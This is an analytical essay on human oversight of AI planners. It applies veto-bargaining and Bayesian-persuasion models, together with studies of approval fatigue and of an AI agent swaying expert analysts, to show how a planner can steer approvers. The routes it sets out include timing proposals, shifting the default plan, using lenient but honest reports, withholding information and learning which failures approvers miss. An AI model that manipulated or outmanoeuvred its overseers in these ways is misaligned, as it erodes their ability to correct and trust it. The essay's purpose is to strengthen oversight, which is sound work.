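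That protection requires the approver's preferences to stay the same and the default to be the plan she accepted. The bypass fails the second condition, because her fallback halfway through was a half-built road. A change of approver means the preferences no longer stay the same. Suppose someone whose ideal is 55 takes over when the default is 50. He accepts 60, since it is as close to his ideal as 50 is. When the first approver returns, the default is 60 and the planner has no reason to propose a change. She is now 30 points from her ideal instead of 20, even though neither approver accepted a plan they considered worse than the default.

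A planner that expects such a change may also hold back. *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) models a proposer whose approver may be replaced before the next decision. A small step today leaves a sympathetic successor less satisfied with the default, and so more willing to accept a large step later. Suppose the next approver's ideal will be 50. If the planner gets 50 today, she will refuse to move any further, but if it gets only 40, she will later accept 60, which is just as far from her ideal. A planner that cares enough about later years will therefore submit 40, and the present approver might take this as a sign that its aims are close to her own.

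Groups that decide by majority have much weaker protection than a single approver. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a proposer who makes a series of proposals, each against the plan that won the previous vote. Only the plan that wins the last vote takes effect. One of the paper's examples has four possible plans, with *z* as the initial default. The preferences below, for a panel of three people, fit that example.

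| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| Member 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Member 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Member 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

With three rounds of voting, the planner proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*, and all three proposals pass. Every member prefers the starting point, *z*, to the final outcome, *w*.

The members look ahead when they vote. In the final round, the planner proposes its favorite among the plans that a majority prefers to the default, which moves the panel from *z* to *y*, from *y* to *x*, or from *x* to *w*. If the members accept *y* in the first round, the remaining two rounds lead to *w*. If they refuse it, *z* remains the default and those rounds lead only to *x*. The first vote is therefore a choice between *w* and *x*, and members 1 and 3 prefer *w*. Any member with a veto could have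 kept the panel at *z*.

Given enough rounds, the proposer gets its favourite plan from any starting point if the decision is "manipulable", meaning that for every plan except the proposer's favourite, there is another that both the proposer and a majority prefer. A decision about a road share alone need not meet this condition, and the three council members described earlier would still stop at 50. But decisions with three or more dimensions almost always meet it, so a planner may gain by packaging road shares, sites and contractors together. Allowing side payments among members also makes a decision manipulable, under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto.

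The outcome depends heavily on the number of rounds. In *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, Diermeier and Fong (2010) let the process continue for as long as the proposer wants to change the result, with only a small chance of an early end. In their example, three people divide ten dollars by majority vote, and one of them makes all the proposals. The default gives the proposer 3, the second person 3 and the third 4. With a single vote, the proposer takes 7, leaves the second person 3 and gives the third nothing. If the proposer can make further proposals, the second person refuses that division, because the third, with nothing left to lose, would then go along with a proposal that took everything from the second as well. The proposer ends up with 4 and the others with 3 each.

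Voters protect one another when the process has no fixed end. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues conclude that a proposer does better with a moderate number of rounds than with one round or an unlimited number, and so has a reason to invent a deadline. A panel overseeing an AI planner would do well not to let the planner set the timetable.

### A whole society's fallback

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend the worry about dependence to entire societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and participation. As AI replaces those contributions, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, and each replacement may look sensible to whoever makes it. The changes can also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need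 many workers can use their wealth to shape the laws that might have protected those workers.

The fallback when people refuse approval worsens for one side and improves for the other. A strike costs an employer much less if it can replace its workers. Similarly, citizens may keep every formal right to refuse while the people and institutions they deal with have less to fear from a refusal.

Critics reply that if AI systems reliably do what their owners want, citizens could also use them to defend their own interests, by having them monitor governments, negotiate and warn of a loss of influence while there is still time to act. They add that people who do no paid work, such as pensioners, keep considerable political power in many countries through votes and property. Whether these replies succeed depends on who controls the capable systems, and on whether laws made while human labour was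 indispensable would survive once it wasn't. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism and give reasons to take it seriously, but they don't estimate how fast it would operate. The skill studies can't fill that gap, because they measure what individuals can do without AI and provide little evidence about how much institutions need those individuals.

### Keeping refusal affordable

The most direct remedy for lost skill is to keep practising without AI. Suppose drafting a plan takes half a day with the planner and four days without it. Drafting one plan in ten unaided raises the average drafting time from 0.5 to 0.85 days, an increase of 70 per cent. If the AI's plans are better, the people affected by the unaided ones also get worse plans, although staff could avoid this by practising on past cases.

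Regular practice without AI may not be enough to preserve skills, either. In the Polish study, doctors performed 47 per cent of the colonoscopies in the later period without AI, and the unaided detection rate still fell, though AI exposure may not have caused the fall.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents erodes the abilities needed to supervise them. They recommend training, procedures that preserve expertise, and rotating overseers to protect their attention. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns other kinds of automation. Rotation also has a drawback in the moving-default model, where a planner shifted the default in its favour because approvers with different preferences took turns. An organisation that rotates approvers could limit this by first agreeing on common criteria for them.

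Staged execution addresses the problem of the half-built bypass. Suppose the city can build the road in two sections for a total of 90 million instead of 80 million, and the first section alone would be worth 40 million. After paying 45 million for the first section, the approver would spend at most 60 million on the second, because that is how much value it adds. The city would therefore pay at most 105 million, compared with 145 million for the undivided road. If the only risk is that the planner demands the highest price the approver would accept, staging is worth the extra 10 million when the chance of that exceeds one in five. Some projects can't be divided this way, and each additional stage requires another decision and adds delay.

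A standing fallback plan would take effect automatically after a refusal. For roads, this might be last year's budget adjusted for inflation. In the road-budget model, a plan that restored the fallback from 0 to 10 would bring the planner's proposal back from 60 to 50. Environmental reviews that include a no-action alternative describe what a refusal would lead to. Such a description would correct the approver's beliefs but wouldn't improve the outcome. A standing plan goes out of date, so somebody has to maintain it and keep the people and equipment to carry it out. If the planner maintains it, the planner controls both the proposal and the alternative.

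Organisations under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to skip all of this, which is an argument for legal duties. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. When a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm must have a plan for leaving that supplier without disrupting its business. The firm must identify alternatives, work out how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house, and test the plan sufficiently. The contract must also provide for a transition period. Firms pay for the tests and any spare capacity they keep.

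DORA addresses dependence on suppliers, and a bank might satisfy it by lining up a second AI company in case the first one fails or raises its prices. But if the bank's staff can no longer draft a plan themselves, the second company's planner would have much the same proposal power as the first. To protect the bank's ability to refuse both planners' proposals, a rule would have to require a timed drill in which staff draft a plan with every AI planner switched off.

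## Why approvers come to follow the planner: the cost of checking

Even staff who can still draft a plan themselves may accept the planner's without checking it closely. Checking takes time, and approvers have less to gain from it when they expect the plan to be good. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled this choice for a boss and a subordinate. The boss in their model keeps every formal right to decide, but may rightly leave most decisions to the subordinate.

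### How much checking is worth the trouble

Suppose a city has several possible routes for a new road, which look alike until somebody studies them. The approver's favourite route would be worth 1 to her, and building nothing would be worth 0. Some routes are so bad that she would rather build nothing than choose blindly. If she studies the routes, she has probability *E* of learning what each is worth. The planner has probability *e* of learning the same.

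If the approver learns, she picks her favourite plan, whatever the planner recommends. If only the planner learns, it recommends its own favourite, which on average gives her a share α of her best possible gain. This share is the congruence between them, and she accepts the plan because α is above 0. If neither learns anything, the city builds nothing.

Suppose studying costs her *E*²/2, so that each step towards certainty costs more than the last. Her expected result is then:

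*E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α − *E*²/2

The approver does best by choosing *E* = 1 − α*e*, where *E* is the probability that she learns the routes. Following the planner already gives her α*e* on average, so learning the routes herself adds only 1 − α*e*. The planner settles the decision when it has learned the routes and she has not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

| Planner's chance of knowing the routes (*e*) | Congruence (α) | Approver's chance of knowing them (*E*) | Share of decisions the planner settles | Approver's expected result |
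|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If congruence is 0.8 and the planner becomes certain to know the routes, the share of decisions it settles rises from a fifth to four fifths. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, real authority has moved to the planner. But the approver's result has improved from 0.58 to 0.82, so she has no reason to regret the change. Trust has a similar effect. When the planner always knows the routes, raising its congruence from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the approver's chance of knowing them from a half to a twentieth.

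All of this assumes she is right about the congruence. Suppose she believes it is 0.8 and sets *E* at 0.2, but the planner's favourite is really worth −1 to her. Her expected result is then −0.62, worse than refusing every plan. She may also be slow to discover the mistake, since she learns what the routes are worth only one time in five.

The example also has her start studying before any plan arrives. If she waits for a proposal instead, she chooses *E* = 1 − α, because once she has a plan, it no longer matters how likely the planner was to produce one. With a congruence of 0.8, she sets *E* at 0.2 in both of the first two rows, and the planner's share of decisions rises from 0.4 in the first to 0.8 in the second. Easier drafting therefore discourages research before a plan arrives, while trust discourages checking at any stage. Coding tools that show their user a finished plan are closer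 to the case where she waits for a proposal.

When plans are easier to draft, the approver also has more of them to check. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the burden of checking depends on the boss's total effort across all her subordinates. If ten plans arrive instead of one, each from a planner with a congruence of 0.8, the approver's chance of fully understanding any one of them falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the planners settle 98 per cent of the decisions.

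Deadlines also make approvers more likely to follow the planner. Aghion and Tirole show that the less time a boss has before a project loses its value, the less she investigates before accepting it. They mention company directors and outside thesis examiners, who usually have to approve what they receive if they get involved only once the documents arrive. The planner that submitted its budget on 20 June would therefore benefit from a hurried check as well as from a poor fallback. They add that a late proposal could itself be a warning, because a subordinate whose favourite project suits the boss has no reason to delay.

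In the model, the difficulty of checking is fixed, but it may increase when a planner does the drafting. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the interviewers' own company, Microsoft. Several found code much harder to review when they had not written it. One spent quite a while working out where to change a font size. Others felt they had to reread everything after each correction, in case the agent had altered something else. If checking becomes twice as hard, the approver in the second row of the table halves her effort and has only a one in ten chance of knowing the routes.

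### Checking when the approver can only refuse

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who knows the options can impose her favourite. An approver who can only accept or refuse what she is given would still accept a plan worth 0.3 after discovering that another was worth 1. Checking therefore helps her only if some plans are worse than refusing.

Suppose accepting a bad plan would leave the approver 4 units worse off than refusing it, and the other plans are good enough that she accepts any plan she hasn't managed to check. If checking is as hard as before, she chooses a probability of managing to check each plan equal to 4 times the share of bad plans.

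| Bad plans among those submitted | Chance that she checks a plan successfully | Bad plans accepted, out of 100 submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 4 |
| 10% | 40% | 6 |
| 5% | 20% | 4 |

A planner that cuts its rate of bad plans from 20 to 10 per cent thus gets more bad plans approved. The approver still gains, because her combined loss from bad plans and checking effort falls from 0.48 to 0.32 per plan. People who suffer from the bad plans but do none of the checking are worse off, and the planner's rate has to fall to 5 per cent before they are back where they started.

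### The case for leaving subordinates alone

Much of Aghion and Tirole's paper is about a benefit of not checking. The subordinate in their model also has to work to learn the options, and he works harder when the boss is less likely to overrule him. A boss may therefore gain by giving her subordinate the formal right to decide, or by taking on so many subordinates that she cannot interfere with them all. They conclude that a firm does best when it is somewhat overloaded.

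That advice does not carry over to the usual kind of AI planner, which drafts when prompted, even if a person rejected its last three plans. An organisation can check such a planner's work as closely as it likes without reducing its effort. Overload therefore reduces the organisation's control without the gain in initiative that Aghion and Tirole could cite in its defence.

Another of their results may apply to AI planners. A well-informed subordinate whose interests differ from the boss's has a reason to withhold information that would help the boss investigate, since an informed boss might overrule him. Training that rewards an AI planner for getting plans accepted could give it a similar reason, even though it has no career to protect.

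Aghion and Tirole also distinguish their model from ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement. In that case, closer monitoring just makes people behave better. Approving a command that might wipe a database resembles monitoring, but judging a plan usually means asking whether a better one exists.

### Commands and plans in Claude Code

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39 per cent of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects that many users approve the action prompts by reflex, which is usually called approval fatigue.

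The two figures are hard to compare. Most commands are harmless, so approving nearly all of them may be correct. The 97 per cent also excludes commands that users' permission rules let through without a prompt. Users may reject a plan only to request a revision. A user who sends a plan back twice and then accepts it has rejected two plans out of three, yet the work goes ahead.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence of inattention. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

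The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers who met the command early in a session blocked it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

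The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

These results warrant caution for several reasons. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results while announcing that auto mode, which relies on the classifier, would become the default. The testers had no stake in the code and may have wanted mainly to finish, whereas a developer whose own database is at risk might check more carefully. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this comparison, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

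The company also has some evidence from real work. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But another AI model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, perhaps to suit the task.

At best, the experiment shows that the classifier succeeds with commands that almost anyone would refuse after reading them. This is little evidence that it, or any other AI approver, could tell a user when the planner has chosen the wrong approach.

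Evidence from outside the company also suggests that people check actions lightly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, not significantly lower than the 67 per cent among the others. Developers who review the finished code carefully apparently do not give the same care to the actions that produce it, even though an action such as reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code.

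Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, which fits Aghion and Tirole's account of trust. In that account, a boss checks more when more is at stake, but the 65 developers working on safety-critical systems reported less close review than the rest for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were also more likely to approve without looking closely (70 per cent, compared with 43 per cent of the others). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it is probably not due only to heavy users hearing about more incidents.

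These are self-reports of habits, from a sample that does not represent developers in general. Still, they make it difficult to explain light checking purely as a sensible way to save effort, because one would then expect the people with the most to lose to check more.

### What an approval rate can and cannot reveal

A planner that anticipates refusals may never have a plan refused, as the road budget showed. Aghion and Tirole make the same point about firms. Anyone who counts how often bosses overrule subordinates has to correct for what they call self-censorship by the subordinates.

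An approver with a lower approval rate does not necessarily check more carefully. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, an approver who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99 per cent. Another who reads nothing and refuses three prompts in a hundred at random approves 97 per cent. The second looks slightly stricter but lets through nearly every dangerous command.

Planted errors can distinguish an attentive approver from an inattentive one when both have high approval rates. Someone inserts a plan or command that the approver ought to refuse, makes sure that accepting it has no effect, and records her decision. Mitchell and colleagues call these items canaries and suggest that an approver who misses one should get a break, different duties or retraining. If she catches 18 of 20 planted errors, her high approval rate probably reflects good submissions. If she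 catches 3, about as many as the paid testers would have caught, it probably reflects inattention.

The results also give a rough estimate of how many dangerous plans were approved. Suppose an approver catches 14 per cent of planted errors and, over the same month, refuses three real plans that prove to be dangerous. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, about 21 dangerous plans reached her and she approved about 18 of them. That is a strong assumption, because a planted command to delete everything is easier to recognise than a plan that rests on a subtle mistake. The true number could be much higher.

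Mitchell and colleagues also propose watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, and for disagreement that declines as work becomes more complex. These signs are easier to collect but ambiguous, because the approver might be getting faster as she learns, or the planner might be improving. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all such measurement is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use for other purposes. An approver who knows about planted errors might also learn to look for those and little else.

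Even with a perfect score, the approver might not get what she wants, because the planner's original proposal of 50 per cent for new roads contained no mistake for her to catch.

### Options that come from the approver

None of the studies here directly counts how often approvers propose an option that the planner had not offered. Such a count would help show whether approvers do more than react.

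The nearest figure comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70 per cent of planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take, but only 20 per cent of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

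This suggests that many users do more than approve the agent's proposals. But the 70 per cent includes decisions about what to build that users make in their opening request, even if they then accept everything the agent proposes. It might also include choosing one of the agent's three suggestions. The attributions also depend on an AI model's reading of the transcripts.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's findings on why users interrupt Claude Code while it is working. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 5 per cent of interruptions were to change the requirements. When Claude Code stopped itself, the most common reason, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed. These categories do not distinguish corrections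 that contain a new option from those that only point out a bug.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 54 per cent of developers said they intervened because an agent had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. The figure doesn't show how often they intervened for this reason or what they asked for instead. Interviews confirm that some approvers come up with options themselves. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' developers would write the crucial piece of code himself and give it to the agent when its planning wasn't making progress. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes another who drafted a plan first and brought it to the agent for testing.

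A proper count would record, for each plan sent back, whether the approver only refused it, commented on it or suggested something new, and whether the accepted plan included her suggestion. Without that count, a 39 per cent rejection rate could mean that users steer their planner or that they just keep asking it to try again.

### Does overseeing wear people down?

The approver in Aghion and Tirole's model could go back to checking whenever she had reason to. Mitchell and colleagues think real overseers may find this difficult because "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone overseeing a busy agent loses practice and has a weaker grasp of what is going on, so she is least prepared to intervene when it matters most. Mitchell and colleagues take the idea from Lisanne Bainbridge, who described it in 1983 as an irony of automation. The evidence on lost skill is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies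 showed, but fatigue could have some of the same effects within an afternoon.

They also describe how the decline could reinforce itself without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users object. A tired approver may accept a plan because its summary is fluent. If the developer treats her approval as a sign of success, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These will make the next approver less careful. A system might also learn which failures approvers tend to miss.

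The best reply is that experienced users have moved their attention to where it does more good. In the study The Decoder reports, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. *The Work Behind Delegation* found that developers concentrated their supervision on the plan so that they would have less to supervise later. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which drew on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 people, likewise found that experienced developers kept control through planning and active supervision, even if they did not read all the code. On this view, little is lost when users approve harmless prompts without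 checking them, particularly if a classifier does the checking better.

This is good evidence against the view that people simply stop overseeing, but weaker evidence that they oversee well. A user who no longer approves each step has to interrupt the agent to stop it, so the change of mode would by itself cause some increase in interruptions. People who persist for 750 sessions may also have been more capable from the start. Moving attention to the plan helps only if the agent follows it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers judged finished work partly by how good the plan had looked, assuming that the agent had followed it.

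Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions while following a plan in progress. They add that agents may be changing too quickly for people to learn how they behave. These are reasons to doubt that adaptation will be enough, but they don't establish a lasting decline. Neither does the paid testers' falling block rate, because it covers single sessions and nobody retested them after a rest. A better test would plant errors in plans over many months and compare approvers who oversee agents every day with similar people who do so occasionally.

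The feedback loop is a separate danger that remains even when users shift their attention to plans. It requires only that users approve carelessly and the developer trains on those approvals, which the developer can choose not to do. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and do not measure it in any deployed system. They recommend checking approvals against independent measures of how well people are overseeing before relying on the approvals as feedback. For instance, a developer could exclude approvals from any session in which the user had just accepted a planted error.

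## How the planner's account of a plan moves the decision

Even a careful approver usually judges a description of the plan, which the planner usually writes. For a proposed bypass, the planner chooses which traffic forecasts to run, which costs to itemise and which risks to mention. Those choices can change the approver's decision even if every sentence in the report is true. Economists study them as Bayesian persuasion, in which one side chooses what evidence the other will see, and the other uses the rules of probability to draw the correct conclusion from it.

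### An honest report that is worth nothing

Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the idea in 2011 with the example of a prosecutor who chooses which investigations to conduct before a judge decides. Their numbers can also be applied to plan review. Suppose 30 of every 100 plans are good and 70 are bad. The approver gains 1 by accepting a good plan, loses 1 by accepting a bad one, and gets 0 by refusing. She therefore accepts a plan if she thinks it has at least a 0.5 chance of being good. The planner wants every plan approved. Without any report, the approver would refuse all 100, since she would lose an average of 0.4 per plan by accepting them.

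Now suppose the planner commits to a reporting rule that the approver knows. All 30 good plans get a favourable report, and so do 30 of the 70 bad ones, picked at random. The other 40 get an unfavourable report. Half of the 60 plans with favourable reports are good, which is just enough for her to accept them. The planner cannot get more than 60 approved, because at least half of what she accepts must be good and there are only 30 good plans.

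The planner can sway the decision without lying by choosing a lenient test. Suppose 30 per cent of plans are good. If all of them pass the test and so do three in seven of the bad ones, an accurate report of the results will get 60 per cent of plans approved.

The approver gains 30 from the good plans and loses 30 on the bad ones, so she ends up with 0, the same as if she had refused everything. With full information, she would accept only the good plans and gain 0.3 per plan. The veto still guarantees that she does no worse on average than by refusing everything, but here she does no better either. She correctly believes that a favourable report means a 50 per cent chance of a good plan, so an audit comparing her forecasts with the results would find no bias.

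Better drafting may not help her.

| Good plans out of 100 | Plans approved | Approver's average result per plan | Her result with full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 45 | 90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 60 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

When a planner improves from 10 good plans in 100 to 45, the approver accepts many more of its plans but is no better off. Once more than half of the plans are good, she benefits, but she would then accept every plan without a report, so the planner has no reason to tell her anything.

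She could do better by accepting only plans with at least a 75 per cent chance of being good. The planner would then have to limit its favourable reports to 40 plans, of which 10 would be bad, and she would gain 0.2 per plan. But when a report indicates a 60 per cent chance, she will be tempted to accept, just as she would rather have accepted 45 per cent for new roads than refused. The higher standard therefore works only if the planner believes that she cannot or will not waive it.

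### Choosing both the plan and the evidence

In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) model a planner who controls both the proposal and the evidence. The approver does not know which plan would suit her best, because that depends on facts neither side has yet. The planner can design any study of those facts. Kim and colleagues argue that earlier work on vetoes underestimated the planner's power by leaving out persuasion.

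Suppose the best share for new roads depends on how fast traffic will grow. The approver's ideal share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent. If she refuses a plan, the share stays at 20 per cent. The planner wants to get it as close to 60 per cent as it can. Kim and colleagues assume that the approver's loss grows with the square of the share's distance from her ideal, so she accepts any plan at least as close to her expected ideal as the fallback is.

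Without a study, her expected ideal is 30, so she accepts anything up to 40, and the planner submits 40. The planner can do better by commissioning a study that reveals only whether her ideal is above or below 20. One time in three, her ideal is below 20 and the share stays where it is. Otherwise, her ideal is between 20 and 60, so her expected ideal rises to 40 and she accepts 60.

| What the approver learns | Plan that takes effect | Average share for new roads | Average squared distance from her ideal |
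|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| Whether her ideal is above 20 | 60 two times in three, otherwise the fallback of 20 | 47 | 400 |
| Her exact ideal, which the planner also learns | Between 20 and 60, depending on her ideal | 40 | 133 |

She learns something true and relevant to her decision from the planner's study, but she ends up no better off than if she had refused every plan, which would also give an average squared distance of 400. She does benefit from the full study, because the planner submits 60 when her ideal is above 40, and she then strictly prefers 60 to the fallback.

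A more cautious planner, whose loss also grows with the square of the distance, would risk fewer refusals. It would use a study that ruled out only ideals below about 7 per cent. It would then submit 47 and get approval 89 per cent of the time, though the approver would still gain nothing.

The planner may also prefer to provide no evidence. If the approver's ideal is certain to lie between 20 and 40, the planner gains nothing by informing her and can submit 40. A missing study therefore does not always mean that the planner is hiding a fault.

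Requiring the planner to submit its plan before seeing the study's results changes nothing in this model, because the planner can submit 60, run the same study and accept a refusal one time in three. If the approver's losses follow a different pattern, the planner may do better by seeing the results first. The approver cannot get a better offer by refusing, since the planner's study leads her to refuse only when no other plan would be preferred by both of them to the fallback. Kim and colleagues find that persuasion helps the proposer most when the two sides' interests are likely to be far apart, which is also when an approver most needs her veto.

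### Claims and proof

All of this assumes that the planner chooses its reporting rule in advance and reports the results truthfully. An AI planner might come close to meeting these conditions if its supplier fixed the tests and the report format, and the approver had seen how hundreds of earlier plans turned out.

If the planner can call any plan good without penalty, an approver who knows that it seeks approval for good and bad plans alike will ignore the claim. She still puts the chance of a good plan at 0.3 and refuses everything. Kim and colleagues likewise conclude that unverifiable talk cannot help a proposer whose aims do not depend on the facts. This result protects only a suspicious approver, since one who takes the claims at face value would accept all 100 plans and lose an average of 0.4 on each.

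If the planner can prove that a good plan is good, and cannot fake a proof, it will provide one for each of the 30 good plans. The approver can then treat a missing proof as a sign that the plan is bad, and gains the full 0.3. If only half of the good plans can be proved good, she gains 0.15, because she cannot tell the other 15 from the 70 bad ones. A software test may come close to proof, but a forecast of traffic in 2040 does not.

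A planner that cannot lie may still benefit from being vague. In the road example, it could learn her exact ideal, reveal only that it is above 20, and still get 60. Kim and colleagues show that this works only if the planner's best strategy leads either to the fallback or to its own favourite plan. The cautious planner that wanted to submit 47 could not rely on vagueness. Whenever her ideal was 40 or more, it would prove this to get 60, so she would infer from a vague report that her ideal was lower.

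### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The approver in these models interprets every report correctly. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (27 October 2026) describes an experiment on how experts respond when an AI agent argues for one side. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. All had experience in causal inference, the use of data to work out what effect something had.

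Each analyst made four decisions about method and then a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to assess all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme. Both options were defensible in every case, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The analysts did not know this. The agent had to make the best honest case for its side and, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

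The analysts chose the agent's favoured method 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that agreement ranged from 81 per cent on which farms to assess to 92 per cent on how to measure productivity. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the full paper by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, estimates that the agent's preference raised the share of analysts choosing an option by 72 percentage points. The probability of a result at least this extreme if the agent had no effect (the p-value) is below 0.001.

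Some analysts had stated a view before the agent made its case. They switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6 per cent of the time when it agreed. The paper reports this effect as 53 percentage points, again with a p-value below 0.001.

These analysts had more power than an approver who can only accept or refuse, since they could have told the agent to use the other method. It is unclear how many were persuaded and how many saw no reason to argue over two reasonable options. That 60 per cent switched is evidence against pure indifference, although some may have held their first view only weakly.

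The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54 per cent of analysts recommended this, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the alternative. Herdagdelen and colleagues' main estimate of the effect is 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, which misses the conventional threshold of 0.05. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* gives a p-value of 0.037 for an analysis that did not adjust for participants' characteristics. It describes both p-values as one-tailed, which would make them weaker evidence than two-tailed values of the same size.

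The researchers' explanation, according to Obozrevatel, is that by this stage the analysts could compare numerical results with a set threshold, a 3 to 4 per cent improvement in productivity. But the agent had already influenced the methods that produced those results. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the programme from the agent's preferences about methods alone, compared with 61 per cent by always guessing the more common recommendation. If that result holds up in another sample, an approver who examines only the final recommendation may be reviewing a decision that the planner has already largely settled.

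The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so forgetfulness does not fully explain this. Mediafax reports that 52 per cent of those who answered the final questionnaire considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these people about as much as it had influenced those who gave it more credit. An approver's signed statement that she used independent judgment is therefore weak evidence that she did.

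UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* notes that the experiment covered only one task. The researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to measure their influence, and they caution that the effect may be weaker in everyday work. Because every option was defensible, the results do not show that analysts would have accepted a bad method. TecnoAndroid adds that following a sound argument is not giving up one's autonomy. That is fair to the individual analyst, but it is still troubling for an organisation that a different coin flip would often have reversed the choice.

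The agent may also have been useful. Mediafax reports that the 50 analysts who used it took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 minutes for 11 others who worked without AI. Three of the 50 made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11. But the 11 had chosen to work without AI and had less experience on average, so the comparison cannot show that the agent caused these differences.

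### When the advice is wrong

Other experiments have tested advice that was wrong. TecnoAndroid describes five, run by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro with 3,132 participants, in which people answered difficult questions and could always say that they did not know. When they saw a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI, they were much less likely to admit ignorance. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. The participants were not reviewing plans, but the result suggests that people sometimes follow AI advice even when it is indefensible.

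### Protecting the approver's judgment

An approver could write down her own view before reading the planner's case, but the 60 per cent switching rate suggests that this would help less than hoped. Suppose every analyst had stated a view on every decision and the agent had disagreed half the time. At the rates in the experiment, analysts would have followed the agent 60 per cent of the time when it disagreed and 94 per cent when it agreed, or 77 per cent overall. That is lower than 86 per cent but well above the 50 per cent expected if they had always kept to their own views.

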